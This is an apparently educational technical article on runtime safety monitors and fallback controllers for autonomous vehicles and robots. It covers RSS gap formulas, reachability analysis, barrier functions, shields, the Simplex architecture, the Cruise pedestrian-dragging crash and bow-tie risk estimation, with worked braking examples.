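If the vehicle ahead is moving, the car needs less room, because that vehicle also takes some distance to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, covers this case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the minimum gap between two cars driving in the same direction as

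- d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² ÷ (2 b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_max), or zero if this is negative

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may still accelerate, at up to a_acc. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the second and fourth terms are zero and the formula reduces to v_r ρ + v_r² ÷ (2 b_min), which is 26.25 metres for the example.

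If the rear car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during its response time, it may reach 16 m/s, and the distance it needs to stop grows to 29.1 metres. If the front car is also travelling at 15 m/s and can't brake harder than 8 m/s², it needs at least 14.1 metres to stop, so the minimum gap is 15.0 metres.

The formula compares only the two total stopping distances. This is enough because the rear car is assumed to brake less hard than the front one, so the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. The rear car may drive freely while the gap is longer than d. When the gap shrinks to d, the car must start braking after its response time, and d already includes the distance it covers before then. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, to confirm that cars following the rule in one lane do not collide.

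The proof assumes that the front car won't brake harder than b_max. If it does, the rear car may hit it. Setting b_max to infinity removes that risk, but the rear car must then treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep 29.1 metres away instead of 15.0. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to choose the values. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, but they don't promise that it will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it.

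The formula doesn't account for obstacles hidden by the vehicle ahead. In the example of the van that changed lanes, with both vehicles at 15 m/s and no acceleration, the minimum gap is 12.2 metres. A car 13 metres behind the van meets that requirement but can't stop for a vehicle that appears 17 metres ahead when the van moves aside. RSS has a separate rule about caution where visibility is limited. Hsu and colleagues describe a stricter condition, that robots in unmapped but static surroundings must always be able to stop within space they have already seen to be free. Under that condition, the car in this example would need 26.25 metres of visible, empty lane.

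### Working backwards from a collision

Few machines have an envelope that someone can derive by hand. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method that treats safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. It starts with a margin g(x), such as the gap to the nearest obstacle, that is negative in every failure state. It then calculates a value V(x), the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

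- V(x) now = the smaller of g(x) and max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) one step later

The calculation starts from V = g at the end of the period and works backwards until the values stop changing. States with a negative value form the backward reachable set, from which the disturbance can force a failure. All other states form the largest possible envelope.

In the braking car example, the margin is the gap, the best command is full braking, and the car's speed falls by 3 m/s in each half-second step.

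| Speed at start of step | Distance covered in the step | Value V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | gap |
| 3 m/s | 0.75 m | gap − 0.75 |
| 6 m/s | 2.25 m | gap − 3 |
| 9 m/s | 3.75 m | gap − 6.75 |
| 12 m/s | 5.25 m | gap − 12 |
| 15 m/s | 6.75 m | gap − 18.75 |

Each row's value is the value in the row above minus the distance covered in that step. The delay adds one more half-second step at a constant 15 m/s, which gives a value of gap − 26.25. If the brakes may deliver anything between 5 and 6 m/s², the worst disturbance is 5 m/s² at every step, and the car needs 30 metres to stop, including the delay.

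The same calculation works for a drone in wind, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, but a drone usually has twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor, so a robot doesn't have to rely only on a table computed before its journey.

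A neural network can approximate V for systems with more variables, but it may give a positive value to a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues note that such networks carry no guarantee by themselves. Statistical guarantees are possible if the training and real environments come from the same distribution, but unexpected weather breaks that assumption.

Planning for the worst case can also be too cautious. If the disturbance includes other drivers who could do anything, there may never be a safe moment for the car to move. Engineers can instead give the disturbance a probability distribution and accept a small chance of failure. Hsu and colleagues consider this approach suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but less so for a car, because the most dangerous situations are so rare that they hardly affect the probability.

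### Barrier functions

A filter that intervenes only at the edge of the envelope can make a car jerk. If the main controller keeps trying to accelerate, the filter repeatedly brakes and releases. Control barrier functions avoid this by limiting how fast the system may approach the edge. A barrier function h(x) is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. The filter permits a command only if

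- rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant (more general versions use an increasing function of h). Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all. With α = 1 per second and a filter that runs every tenth of a second, h can lose at most about a tenth of its value in each cycle, so it never reaches zero.

For the car, ignoring the delay, a suitable function is h = gap − v² ÷ 12, the distance left over after full braking. The gap shrinks at speed v, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration u, so h changes at the rate −v − v × u ÷ 6. With α = 1, the condition becomes

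- u ≤ 6 × h ÷ v − 6

| Gap at 15 m/s | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 21.25 m | +2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 11.25 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 25 m | 6.25 m | −3.5 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² |

If the main controller wants to hold its speed, the filter does nothing at 40 metres, brakes gently at 30 and brakes fully at 18.75. In general, it chooses the permitted command closest to the controller's own:

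- minimise ½‖u − u_task‖², subject to the condition on h

For the car, the answer is the lower of the two accelerations. For a robot with many motors, it comes from solving a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve in every control cycle if the motion depends linearly on the command. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed this approach with cars in mind and combined the safety condition with performance goals.

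The hard part is finding h. The gap alone does not work because its rate of change is −v, which no brake command can alter instantly. At 15 m/s and 10 metres with α = 1, no command satisfies the condition. The value V from the Hamilton-Jacobi method is a valid barrier function if it is smooth enough, but computing it is subject to the same six-variable limit. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) describes how to build barrier functions for complex robots from those of simpler models.

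A valid barrier function can still prevent a robot from completing its task. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) examines filters that create new resting points, to which the system returns after a small push. A robot whose goal lies directly behind a pillar might stop safely in front of the pillar and not reach the goal.

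### Shields

When a system, or a simplified model of it, has a finite number of states and actions, engineers can compute a shield, which permits an action only if the system can avoid a violation forever afterwards. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculation as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation and the system tries to prevent one. The shield allows every action that leaves the system in a position from which it can still win.

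Suppose a toy car's speed is the number of cells it moves per step, from zero to three. At the start of each step, it can keep its speed or change it by one. The car is at speed 2, with four free cells before an obstacle. If it slows down or holds its speed, it can still stop in time. If it accelerates, it moves three cells and has one left, but it must move at least two on the next step, so it hits the obstacle. The shield therefore blocks acceleration, even though accelerating would not cause a collision on the current step.

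*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes placing a shield either before the learned controller, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it checks the controller's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The shield can therefore protect a system while it is still learning by trial and error.

Storing the safe actions for every state the system can reach becomes impractical for large models. A shield can instead analyse only the next few steps while the system is running. Könighofer and colleagues warn that one such method has no upper limit on its computing time, so it suits only systems that can safely wait for an answer. Other shields block actions whose probability of remaining safe is below a threshold. These shields can handle uncertain surroundings but cannot guarantee safety.

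### Checking a single manoeuvre

Rollout methods avoid computing the whole envelope. In every control cycle, the filter simulates the proposed command followed by a fallback manoeuvre, such as full braking. It accepts the command only if the simulation reaches a known safe state, such as standing still, without a collision.

Suppose the car is 28 metres from the stopped vehicle and its controller proposes to hold 15 m/s for another tenth of a second. That would leave 26.5 metres, just enough for the fallback, so the filter accepts. In the next cycle, the same proposal would leave 25 metres, which is too little, so the filter rejects it and brakes. Braking is certain to work because the filter checked it one cycle earlier. When the motion is uncertain, the filter has to simulate a growing set of all possible states, and the whole set must stay clear of obstacles.

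A better fallback makes the filter less restrictive. If the car could steer around the obstacle, a filter whose only fallback is braking would intervene sooner than necessary. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such filters by the set of states in which each does not override the main controller.

| Method | Work in advance | Work in each cycle | Main limit on size | Main source of excess caution |
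|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS formula | Choose the parameters | One formula per nearby vehicle | Needs a hand-derived formula for each type of situation | Assumed braking and acceleration |
| Hamilton-Jacobi | Solve for every state | Look up a value | About six continuous variables | Worst-case disturbances |
| Barrier function | Find a valid h | Small optimisation | Finding h for complex motion | h may cover only part of the largest envelope |
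| Shield | Solve a game over all states | Look up the safe actions | Number of states | Coarse division into states |
| Rollout | Design a fallback | Simulate the fallback | Computing time per cycle | A weak fallback |

Engineers can combine these methods. Hsu and colleagues describe training a neural network as the fallback, then checking its manoeuvres by rollout before each command. The network needs no guarantee of its own, because a poor network only makes the filter intervene more often. This seems a better use of learning than trusting a network to decide where the envelope ends, although the check still needs a sound model of how the system moves.

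### Does the real machine match the model?

A proof about a model applies to a real machine only while the machine behaves like the model. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed a way to check this at runtime. Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller sets the flow f, in litres per second, at least once every ε seconds. They prove that the level x never exceeds the maximum m if the controller always chooses

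- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) ÷ ε

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 8, and the controller runs every 4 seconds. The flow may then be at most 0.5 litres per second. From the model and its proof, ModelPlex derives formulas for three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect. It would replace a command of 0.7 litres per second with one that the proof covers.
- The model monitor compares successive measurements. After 4 seconds at 0.25 litres per second, the level should have risen from 8 to 9. A reading of 9.4 does not fit the model, perhaps because a valve has stuck.
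- The prediction monitor checks whether the tank could overflow before the next measurement if the real flow differs from the model by up to a stated amount.

An alarm that checked only for overflow would come too late. The model monitor can also be late, because it detects a deviation that has already happened. The prediction monitor is meant to prevent this, but it needs a limit on how far reality can differ from the model. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible without one.

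The monitors need only simple arithmetic at runtime. Most of the work is in the proof, which took 38 steps for the tank and 3,350 for a ground robot that avoids collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* used monitors derived from its proof to measure how closely simulated cars followed the RSS model.

A model monitor on the braking car would predict that full braking cuts the speed by 0.6 m/s every tenth of a second. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², the speed falls by 0.2 m/s, and the monitor can detect the mismatch almost at once. But that is already too late to stop in time, because the car began braking 26.25 metres from the obstacle and needs 63.75 metres. The car's steady approach would not have revealed the ice any earlier.

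### Wrong estimates

An envelope is only as good as the model of the motion and the estimate of the current state. For a car that relies on a camera network, the estimate is probably the greater worry. Suppose the network overestimates the gap by 3 metres. The filter begins to brake when the measured gap is 26.25 metres, but the true gap is 23.25. The car covers 7.5 metres during the delay and has 15.75 left for braking:

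- impact speed = √(15² − 2 × 6 × 15.75) = √36 = 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h

The filter has done everything its proof requires. Comparing successive estimates misses this constant error, and so would a model monitor that uses the same camera.

The simplest reply is to add a margin for each possible error.

| Assumption | Gap needed at a measured 15 m/s |
|---|---|
| All values exact | 26.25 m |
| Gap up to 3 m shorter than measured | 29.25 m |
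| Speed up to 1 m/s higher than measured | 29.3 m |
| Braking as weak as 5 m/s² | 30.0 m |
| All three | 36.6 m |

A speed error of 1 m/s matters as much as a gap error of 3 metres. Allowing for all three errors adds more than 10 metres to every approach, although they will seldom be at their worst together. Similarly, if the sensor in Mitsch and Platzer's tank may be wrong by 0.4 litres, the highest permitted flow falls from 0.5 to 0.4 litres per second, even when the reading is exact.

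The developers also have to know how large the error can be, because a conformal range limits how often an error exceeds the margin, but not by how much. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report an uncertainty that depends on the situation, and mark its output as unknown when its assumptions fail. The margin could then be small on a clear day and larger in rain, if the software detects the rain's effect.

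Independent sensors are another remedy. A filter that uses the shorter of the camera's and the radar's distance estimates overestimates the distance only if both sensors do, but it brakes needlessly whenever either estimate is too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy to make their safety target of at most one fatality in 10⁹ hours of driving testable. Checking that target directly would take about 10⁹ hours, but they argue that about 10⁵ hours of recorded data would be enough with separate sensing subsystems.

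That saving depends on the subsystems failing independently. Suppose the camera misses an obstacle once in 10⁵ hours, and in 1 per cent of those cases the radar misses it too because both have trouble in heavy rain. The joint failure rate is then one in 10⁷ hours, which is 100 times the target rate if every joint failure is fatal.

Barrier functions can also include the error in their condition. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, studied errors in the model of the motion. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, dealt with errors in the state estimate. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε, their filter requires

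- estimated rate of change of h − ε × (A + B × ‖u‖) ≥ −α × h

Here the filter calculates h from the estimated state. The constants A and B describe how sharply the terms of the original condition can change between nearby states. The extra term makes the condition stricter for larger errors and, because of ‖u‖, for larger commands. The optimisation is then a second-order cone program, which is slightly harder to solve than a quadratic program but can still be solved while the system runs.

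The filter was tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the vehicle's position and tilt from a camera. The Segway left its safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside with the stricter filter, which was set for errors of up to 0.2. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, just over the assumed limit, so the result depended slightly on luck or on slack in the bound. The test also covered only one simulated vehicle, seen by a fixed camera.

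For the car, if only the gap can be wrong and α = 1, the stricter condition amounts to subtracting 3 metres from h. This can require harder braking than the brakes can deliver. Suppose the estimated gap has been 3 metres too long and becomes exact just as the true gap reaches 18.75 metres. The filter suddenly requires braking at 7.2 m/s², although 6 m/s² would still be enough (again ignoring the delay). Dean and colleagues prove their theorem without the limits that real brakes put on commands. In practice, they let the filter violate the condition at a penalty so that it always finds a command, but this weakens the guarantee.

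The filter also needs a limit on the error in every state, whereas developers usually measure a network's average error. Dean and colleagues use a simplified model in which the error is at most

- L × γ + σ ÷ √N

where N is the number of training images from states within a distance γ of the current one, L measures how fast the error grows with that distance, and σ reflects noise in the labels. Halving the second term takes four times as many images, and developers need the most images where the barrier condition tolerates the least error. For the Segway, they could take pictures over a regular grid of positions and tilts. Nobody can do that for every vehicle, road and kind of weather.

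Their theory also assumes that each image corresponds to only one state. The unusually small car from earlier breaks this assumption because its image could show either of two gaps, so the margin would have to cover both.

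## What should the system do when a monitor raises an alarm?

An alarm prevents harm only if it leads to a safer action in time, so engineers have to decide beforehand what takes over, how early it does so, and when the main controller may resume control.

### Two controllers and a switch

The usual starting point is the Simplex architecture. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), it was then about 20 years old, so it predates today's neural networks. It has three parts, which Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe as follows:

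- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified that it is safe.
- The baseline controller is simpler, and its developers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
- The decision module, also verified, determines which of the two controls the machine.

In the braking car, the main controller with its camera network is the advanced controller, and the radar braking system is the baseline. The radar system can't drive the car to its destination and doesn't need to. Zheng and colleagues describe this arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can output any command, but its commands reach the brakes only while the conditions for trusting it hold.

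A state is recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. The recoverable states are therefore a safety envelope for that controller only, and the best possible controller might keep the system safe from more states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that some designs combine several fallback controllers to reduce the excess caution that comes from relying on one.

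### When to switch

Suppose the decision module checks the state every T seconds, and a switch takes τ seconds to have any effect. At one check, the module finds nothing wrong and leaves the advanced controller in charge. At the next, T seconds later, it finds a problem and switches, but the advanced controller's last commands go on moving the machine for another τ seconds. The baseline controller therefore takes over T + τ seconds after the last satisfactory check, and it can help only if the state is still recoverable then. This gives the switching condition:

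- leave the advanced controller in charge only if every state it could reach within T + τ seconds is recoverable

For the car, let τ be the 0.5-second reaction delay, and let the radar system brake at 6 m/s². If the module checks every tenth of a second, the main controller may have another 0.6 seconds of influence. At a constant 15 m/s, the car covers 9 metres in that time and then needs 18.75 metres to stop, so the module must switch when the gap falls below 27.75 metres. If the main controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² instead, the car could reach 16.2 m/s and would need 31.2 metres. Less frequent checks require larger gaps:

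| Time between checks | Gap needed if the car holds 15 m/s | Gap needed if it may accelerate at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 27.75 m | 31.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 33.75 m | 40.1 m |
| 1 s | 41.25 m | 51.75 m |

The last column assumes worst-case behavior from the main controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead predicts the next state from the command the main controller proposes, so that controller can stay in control longer.

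Mehmood and colleagues write the condition with a barrier function h, which is positive in recoverable states. The system switches when h < λ, where λ is the fastest rate at which h can currently fall multiplied by the time between checks. This rule takes very little computation but is slightly inexact. With the switching delay included, it gives the accelerating car a limit of 30.75 metres, which is about half a metre too short because h falls faster as the car speeds up. Using the fastest rate at any point in the next 0.6 seconds would correct this.

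Mehmood and colleagues mainly address groups of robots, where one robot's ability to recover depends on what its neighbours do. Two robots heading towards each other could avoid a collision if either braked hard, but neither has access to the other's plan. The method splits the safety condition for each pair into two halves and makes each robot satisfy its own half. The robots then don't need to reach an agreement, but they sometimes brake when one of them could safely have continued.

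### Switching back

If the module uses the same limit for switching to the baseline controller and back, the two controllers can alternate rapidly. The baseline brings the machine just inside the limit, the advanced controller pushes it out again, and the baseline has to step back in. To prevent this, Mehmood and colleagues return control only when h exceeds m × λ, where m is greater than 1. Suppose h can fall by at most 2 metres between checks and m is 5. The baseline takes over when h drops below 2 metres and keeps control until h is above 10. Even if the advanced controller then reduces h as fast as it can, the module will not have to switch again before the fifth check.

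Requiring the system to stay under the baseline controller for a minimum time, called a dwell time, has a similar effect. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* explains that a dwell time may be necessary because switching too quickly between two controllers can make the combination unstable, even when each is stable on its own.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) avoids abrupt switches between the two controllers by blending their commands with weights that change gradually. But a proof that the baseline's commands are safe doesn't cover a blend. If one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the average command steers straight into it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists the difficulty of certifying blended commands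 as a reason to prefer a plain switch.

### Where to put the check

A check can sit before the learned model, after it, or just before the actuators (the brakes, motor and steering).

| Position | Example of what it can catch | Example of what it misses | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter, before the network | Mud on the lens | An ordinary image that the network gets wrong | Discard the image |
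| Output check, after the network | An estimate of 45 m when the radar measures 30 m | A correct estimate followed by a bad plan | Discard or replace the estimate |
| Command filter, before the actuators | A command to hold 15 m/s at a gap of 26 m | An error in the filter's own measurement of the gap | Change the command or switch controllers |

An input filter can react first, but it has the least information about the consequences. A command filter can stop a dangerous command whatever caused it, including a mistake in the planner, so it is the natural final safeguard. However, it needs a trustworthy measurement of the vehicle's state, and it can't detect the problem until a dangerous command arrives. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining responses. The system could modify a single bad command and keep using the learned controller, but transfer control if an assumption behind that controller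 has failed.

A command can also become unsafe after it has passed its check. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language-model planner that generates a command to restart a conveyor. The model takes about a second, and the command may then wait for confirmation. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command still looks valid when it arrives, but the conditions that justified it no longer hold.

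Checking again just before release, using a copy of the machine's state, narrows this gap but does not close it. In tests on emulated and physical equipment, such checks missed pauses that came between a few milliseconds and just over 100 milliseconds after a command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller that held the original state caught them all. In the most thorough form of this check, each command carried the version number of the state the planner had relied on, and the controller refused the command if that number had since changed. This also caught pauses that someone had already undone. The number must cover only the relevant part of the state, because with a single number for the whole plant, unrelated changes could make the controller refuse every valid command.

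The remedy only partly works for a car, because no component has a definitive record of the gap to another vehicle, as a controller can have of whether a conveyor is paused. The car can only allow for the age of its measurements. At 15 m/s, a reading 100 milliseconds old may overstate the gap by 1.5 metres.

### Building the trusted part

Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, which means establishing that a function is safe before it is used. Runtime assurance is meant for functions too complex to assure at design time, and for off-the-shelf products not developed to aerospace standards. The earlier version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered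 only unmanned aircraft.

F3269 sets out the components of a runtime-assurance system and gives requirements and best practices for determining its safe boundaries and coverage. AI Standards Hub's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, a summary of the standard's scope, adds that these components must meet the design assurance level set by a safety assessment. This level determines how rigorously developers must build and check a component, based on the harm its failure could cause. Developers must therefore verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but can leave a neural network unverified.

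That arrangement protects the aircraft only if the trusted parts keep working when the network fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three parts run on one computer and its operating system crashes, the baseline controller and the decision module may stop as well. Restarting the computer can clear such a fault, but the switching condition must then account for the restart time. A half-second restart would add 7.5 metres to the gap the car needs at a constant 15 m/s.

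Sensors can cause shared failures too. Separate computers would not help if the decision module and the main controller relied on the same camera network.

Writing the monitors also takes experts a long time. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed letting foundation models, such as large language models, draft monitors and safety constraints from written requirements. A separate tool, such as a model checker or a proof assistant, would compare each draft with a formal specification and either accept it or return a counterexample for the next attempt. The foundation model would stay outside the trusted part of the system, because acceptance would depend on the specification and the checker.

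Suppose a model drafts the rule "leave the main controller in charge while the gap exceeds 30 metres". The rule is safe at a constant 15 m/s, but the checker finds that the car needs 45.3 metres at 20 m/s and returns that case. The model then drafts a rule that depends on speed, and the checker accepts it. But if the specification assumes a dry road, the accepted rule will still fail on ice. Zheng and colleagues recognise that a valid formula can misrepresent the requirement, so they also want people to review the specifications. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't report a trial of such monitors, so we don't know how much work the method would save.

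### Why rejecting an output is not enough

The car keeps moving after an output check rejects a bad estimate. If the check rejects every estimate for one second, the car travels 15 metres without a new measurement from the camera. The planner could subtract the distance travelled from the last accepted estimate, but that works only if the estimate was right and the other vehicle has not moved. It could also brake hard, but another vehicle might then hit the car from behind. If the planner is programmed to treat a missing estimate as an empty road, rejecting an estimate that is a few metres wrong would be more dangerous than using it.

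A fallback that sounds safe can create a new hazard. A drone that lands whenever its camera network fails may come down on a busy road. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore argue in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* that the vehicle should change how it behaves before any alarm, so that a safe fallback is always available.

Their method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. At each step, theirs makes both a normal plan and a fallback plan, subject to these conditions:

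- both plans begin with the same command
- the fallback plan uses only measurements that do not depend on the network, such as speed
- the fallback plan stays safe for every disturbance in the assumed range and every estimation error up to a chosen limit
- the fallback plan ends in a recovery set, where the vehicle can remain safe without the network

For the drone, the recovery set might consist of all landed positions away from the road. The method depends on the shared first command. If the alarm goes off one step later, the drone has already begun its fallback plan and can continue with it without relying on the failed network for a new one.

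In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land. It slowed down and kept the landing area behind it within reach until it found a safe plan for landing on the far side. A second drone, flown by a comparison controller, looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, and it came down in the forbidden strip. The first drone had a perfect monitor, so the result concerns only the planning.

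Sinha and colleagues tested the planning and a real monitor together on a simulated aircraft that taxied along a runway. Its network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. The monitor scored images with an autoencoder, and the researchers set its threshold using 100 recorded runs. From each run in which the network failed, they used only the first moment when its error exceeded the limit, so correlation between frames did not distort the threshold.

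If n such failures have been recorded, the chance of missing a new one is at most δ + 1 ÷ (n + 1), where δ is a number the developers choose. Keeping this bound to 5 per cent requires at least 20 recorded failures. If conditions have changed since the recordings, the bound rises by the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new failures. In the tests, with a limit of 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the permitted area. More than 80 per cent of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

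These results depend on accurate fallback measurements and on the aircraft being safe once it stops. On a real runway, a stopped aircraft might be in the path of another. The method also can't yet return control to the network after an alarm, so an alarm caused by a brief rain shower would end the trip.

The same idea would limit the braking car's speed. If its radar detects stopped vehicles reliably only within 30 metres, the car can't depend on the radar as a fallback above about 15.7 m/s (57 km/h), even when the camera is working well.

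### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over towards the side of the road. Cruise commissioned the report with these findings from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed it with a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024).

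*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from that report and an accompanying analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h and stopped 1.78 seconds later. After about a twentieth of a second, it started moving again and reached 12 km/h. Its collision detector had wrongly classified the event as a side impact, and the software responded by manoeuvring towards a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this industry term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee that the risk is minimal.

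The taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because the pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, and the software treated the slip as a fault in the car's movement. The software never recognised that someone was under the car, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The collision detector relied on the car's tracking of nearby objects just before impact, and the car's own body had partly hidden the pedestrian from its lidar. The fallback therefore depended on perception that had already failed. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car's estimate of its own position was also wrong. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, warned in the recall notice that the collision detection subsystem could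 make a car try to pull over after a crash, and that this movement could increase the risk of injury.

Cruise paid for both investigations, parts of Exponent's analysis are blacked out, and Quinn Emanuel was not asked to assess the car's safety engineering. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present the company as favourably as possible. The account of the dragging is still damaging to Cruise, which makes it more credible.

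Pulling over may be sensible after a minor scrape, since a stopped car blocks traffic and may be hit. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under or beside the car, and the software did not confirm that first. Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged designs that moved cars out of the road too quickly.

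### Handing over to a person

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already pulling over. If it had stayed where it was, they might have prevented the dragging.

A moving car has less time. If a person needs five seconds to take over the braking car, the switching condition requires a gap of about 95 metres at a constant 15 m/s, compared with 27.75 metres for the radar system. Even that gap is enough only if the person understands the situation and brakes as hard as the radar system would. Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier designs for assuming that a handover to a human is safe. A handover is more plausible as a second step, after an automatic fallback has brought the vehicle to a state in which it can wait.

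The person also needs to know what went wrong. Zheng and colleagues want systems to report why they intervened, which assumption failed, and whether the safe controller already has control. They also call for research on predicting handovers early enough for people to prepare.

### Restricting a whole fleet

Some problems call for a response from someone outside the vehicle. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and an incident on Highway 280 involving highway patrol vehicles. A widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to pass officers who were holding back traffic. The department said the cars had repeatedly entered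 construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it was the second such halt in 2026.

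The department's reasons describe what the cars did, not which component failed, so we cannot tell whether an on-board monitor missed something or raised an alarm that led to the wrong response. The order effectively removes freeways from the cars' operational design domain. That makes sense for a fleet that runs similar software, because a weakness in one car is probably present in the others, and the order keeps cars away from freeway construction closures even if they cannot recognise them. But it rules out freeway trips that the cars would have completed safely, and it will remain in force until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

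## How can several monitors be combined into one estimate of risk?

A vehicle with several monitors has to decide what to do when they disagree. In light rain, the braking car's anomaly detector may raise an alarm while the camera and radar still measure the same gap. The simplest rule is to switch to the fallback whenever any monitor raises an alarm. With five independent monitors that each raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of trips, this would interrupt almost 5 per cent of trips. Waiting until all five raise an alarm would remove nearly all the false alarms, but the car would not respond to a danger that even one monitor can't detect. Neither rule accounts for how much each alarm changes the chance of a crash.

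### Threats, barriers and crashes

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates the risk of an accident with a bow-tie diagram, which traces how an ordinary event can lead to one. Threats, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, are on the left. They can lead to a "top event" in the middle, where the system loses control of the hazard, and then to consequences on the right, such as a collision. Barriers on the connecting lines can stop the sequence.

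In the simulated car, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is a learned controller that uses camera images. If it fails, the car approaches an obstacle at an unsafe speed, which is the top event. The last barrier is an emergency brake that relies on radar.

ReSonAte, their framework, calculates how often each event occurs from the frequency of the event before it:

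- R(later event | s) = R(earlier event | s) × P(barrier 1 fails | s) × P(barrier 2 fails | s) × …

Here R is a frequency and s is the current state, which consists of known faults, conditions such as rain, and the outputs of the monitors. Where several threats lead to the same top event, their contributions add up. For the simulated car this gives

- R(unsafe approach | s) = [R(pedestrian | s) + R(vehicle | s)] × P(controller fails | s)
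- R(collision | s) = R(unsafe approach | s) × P(emergency brake fails | s)

The two threats share one failure probability because the controller coped about equally well with pedestrians and vehicles.

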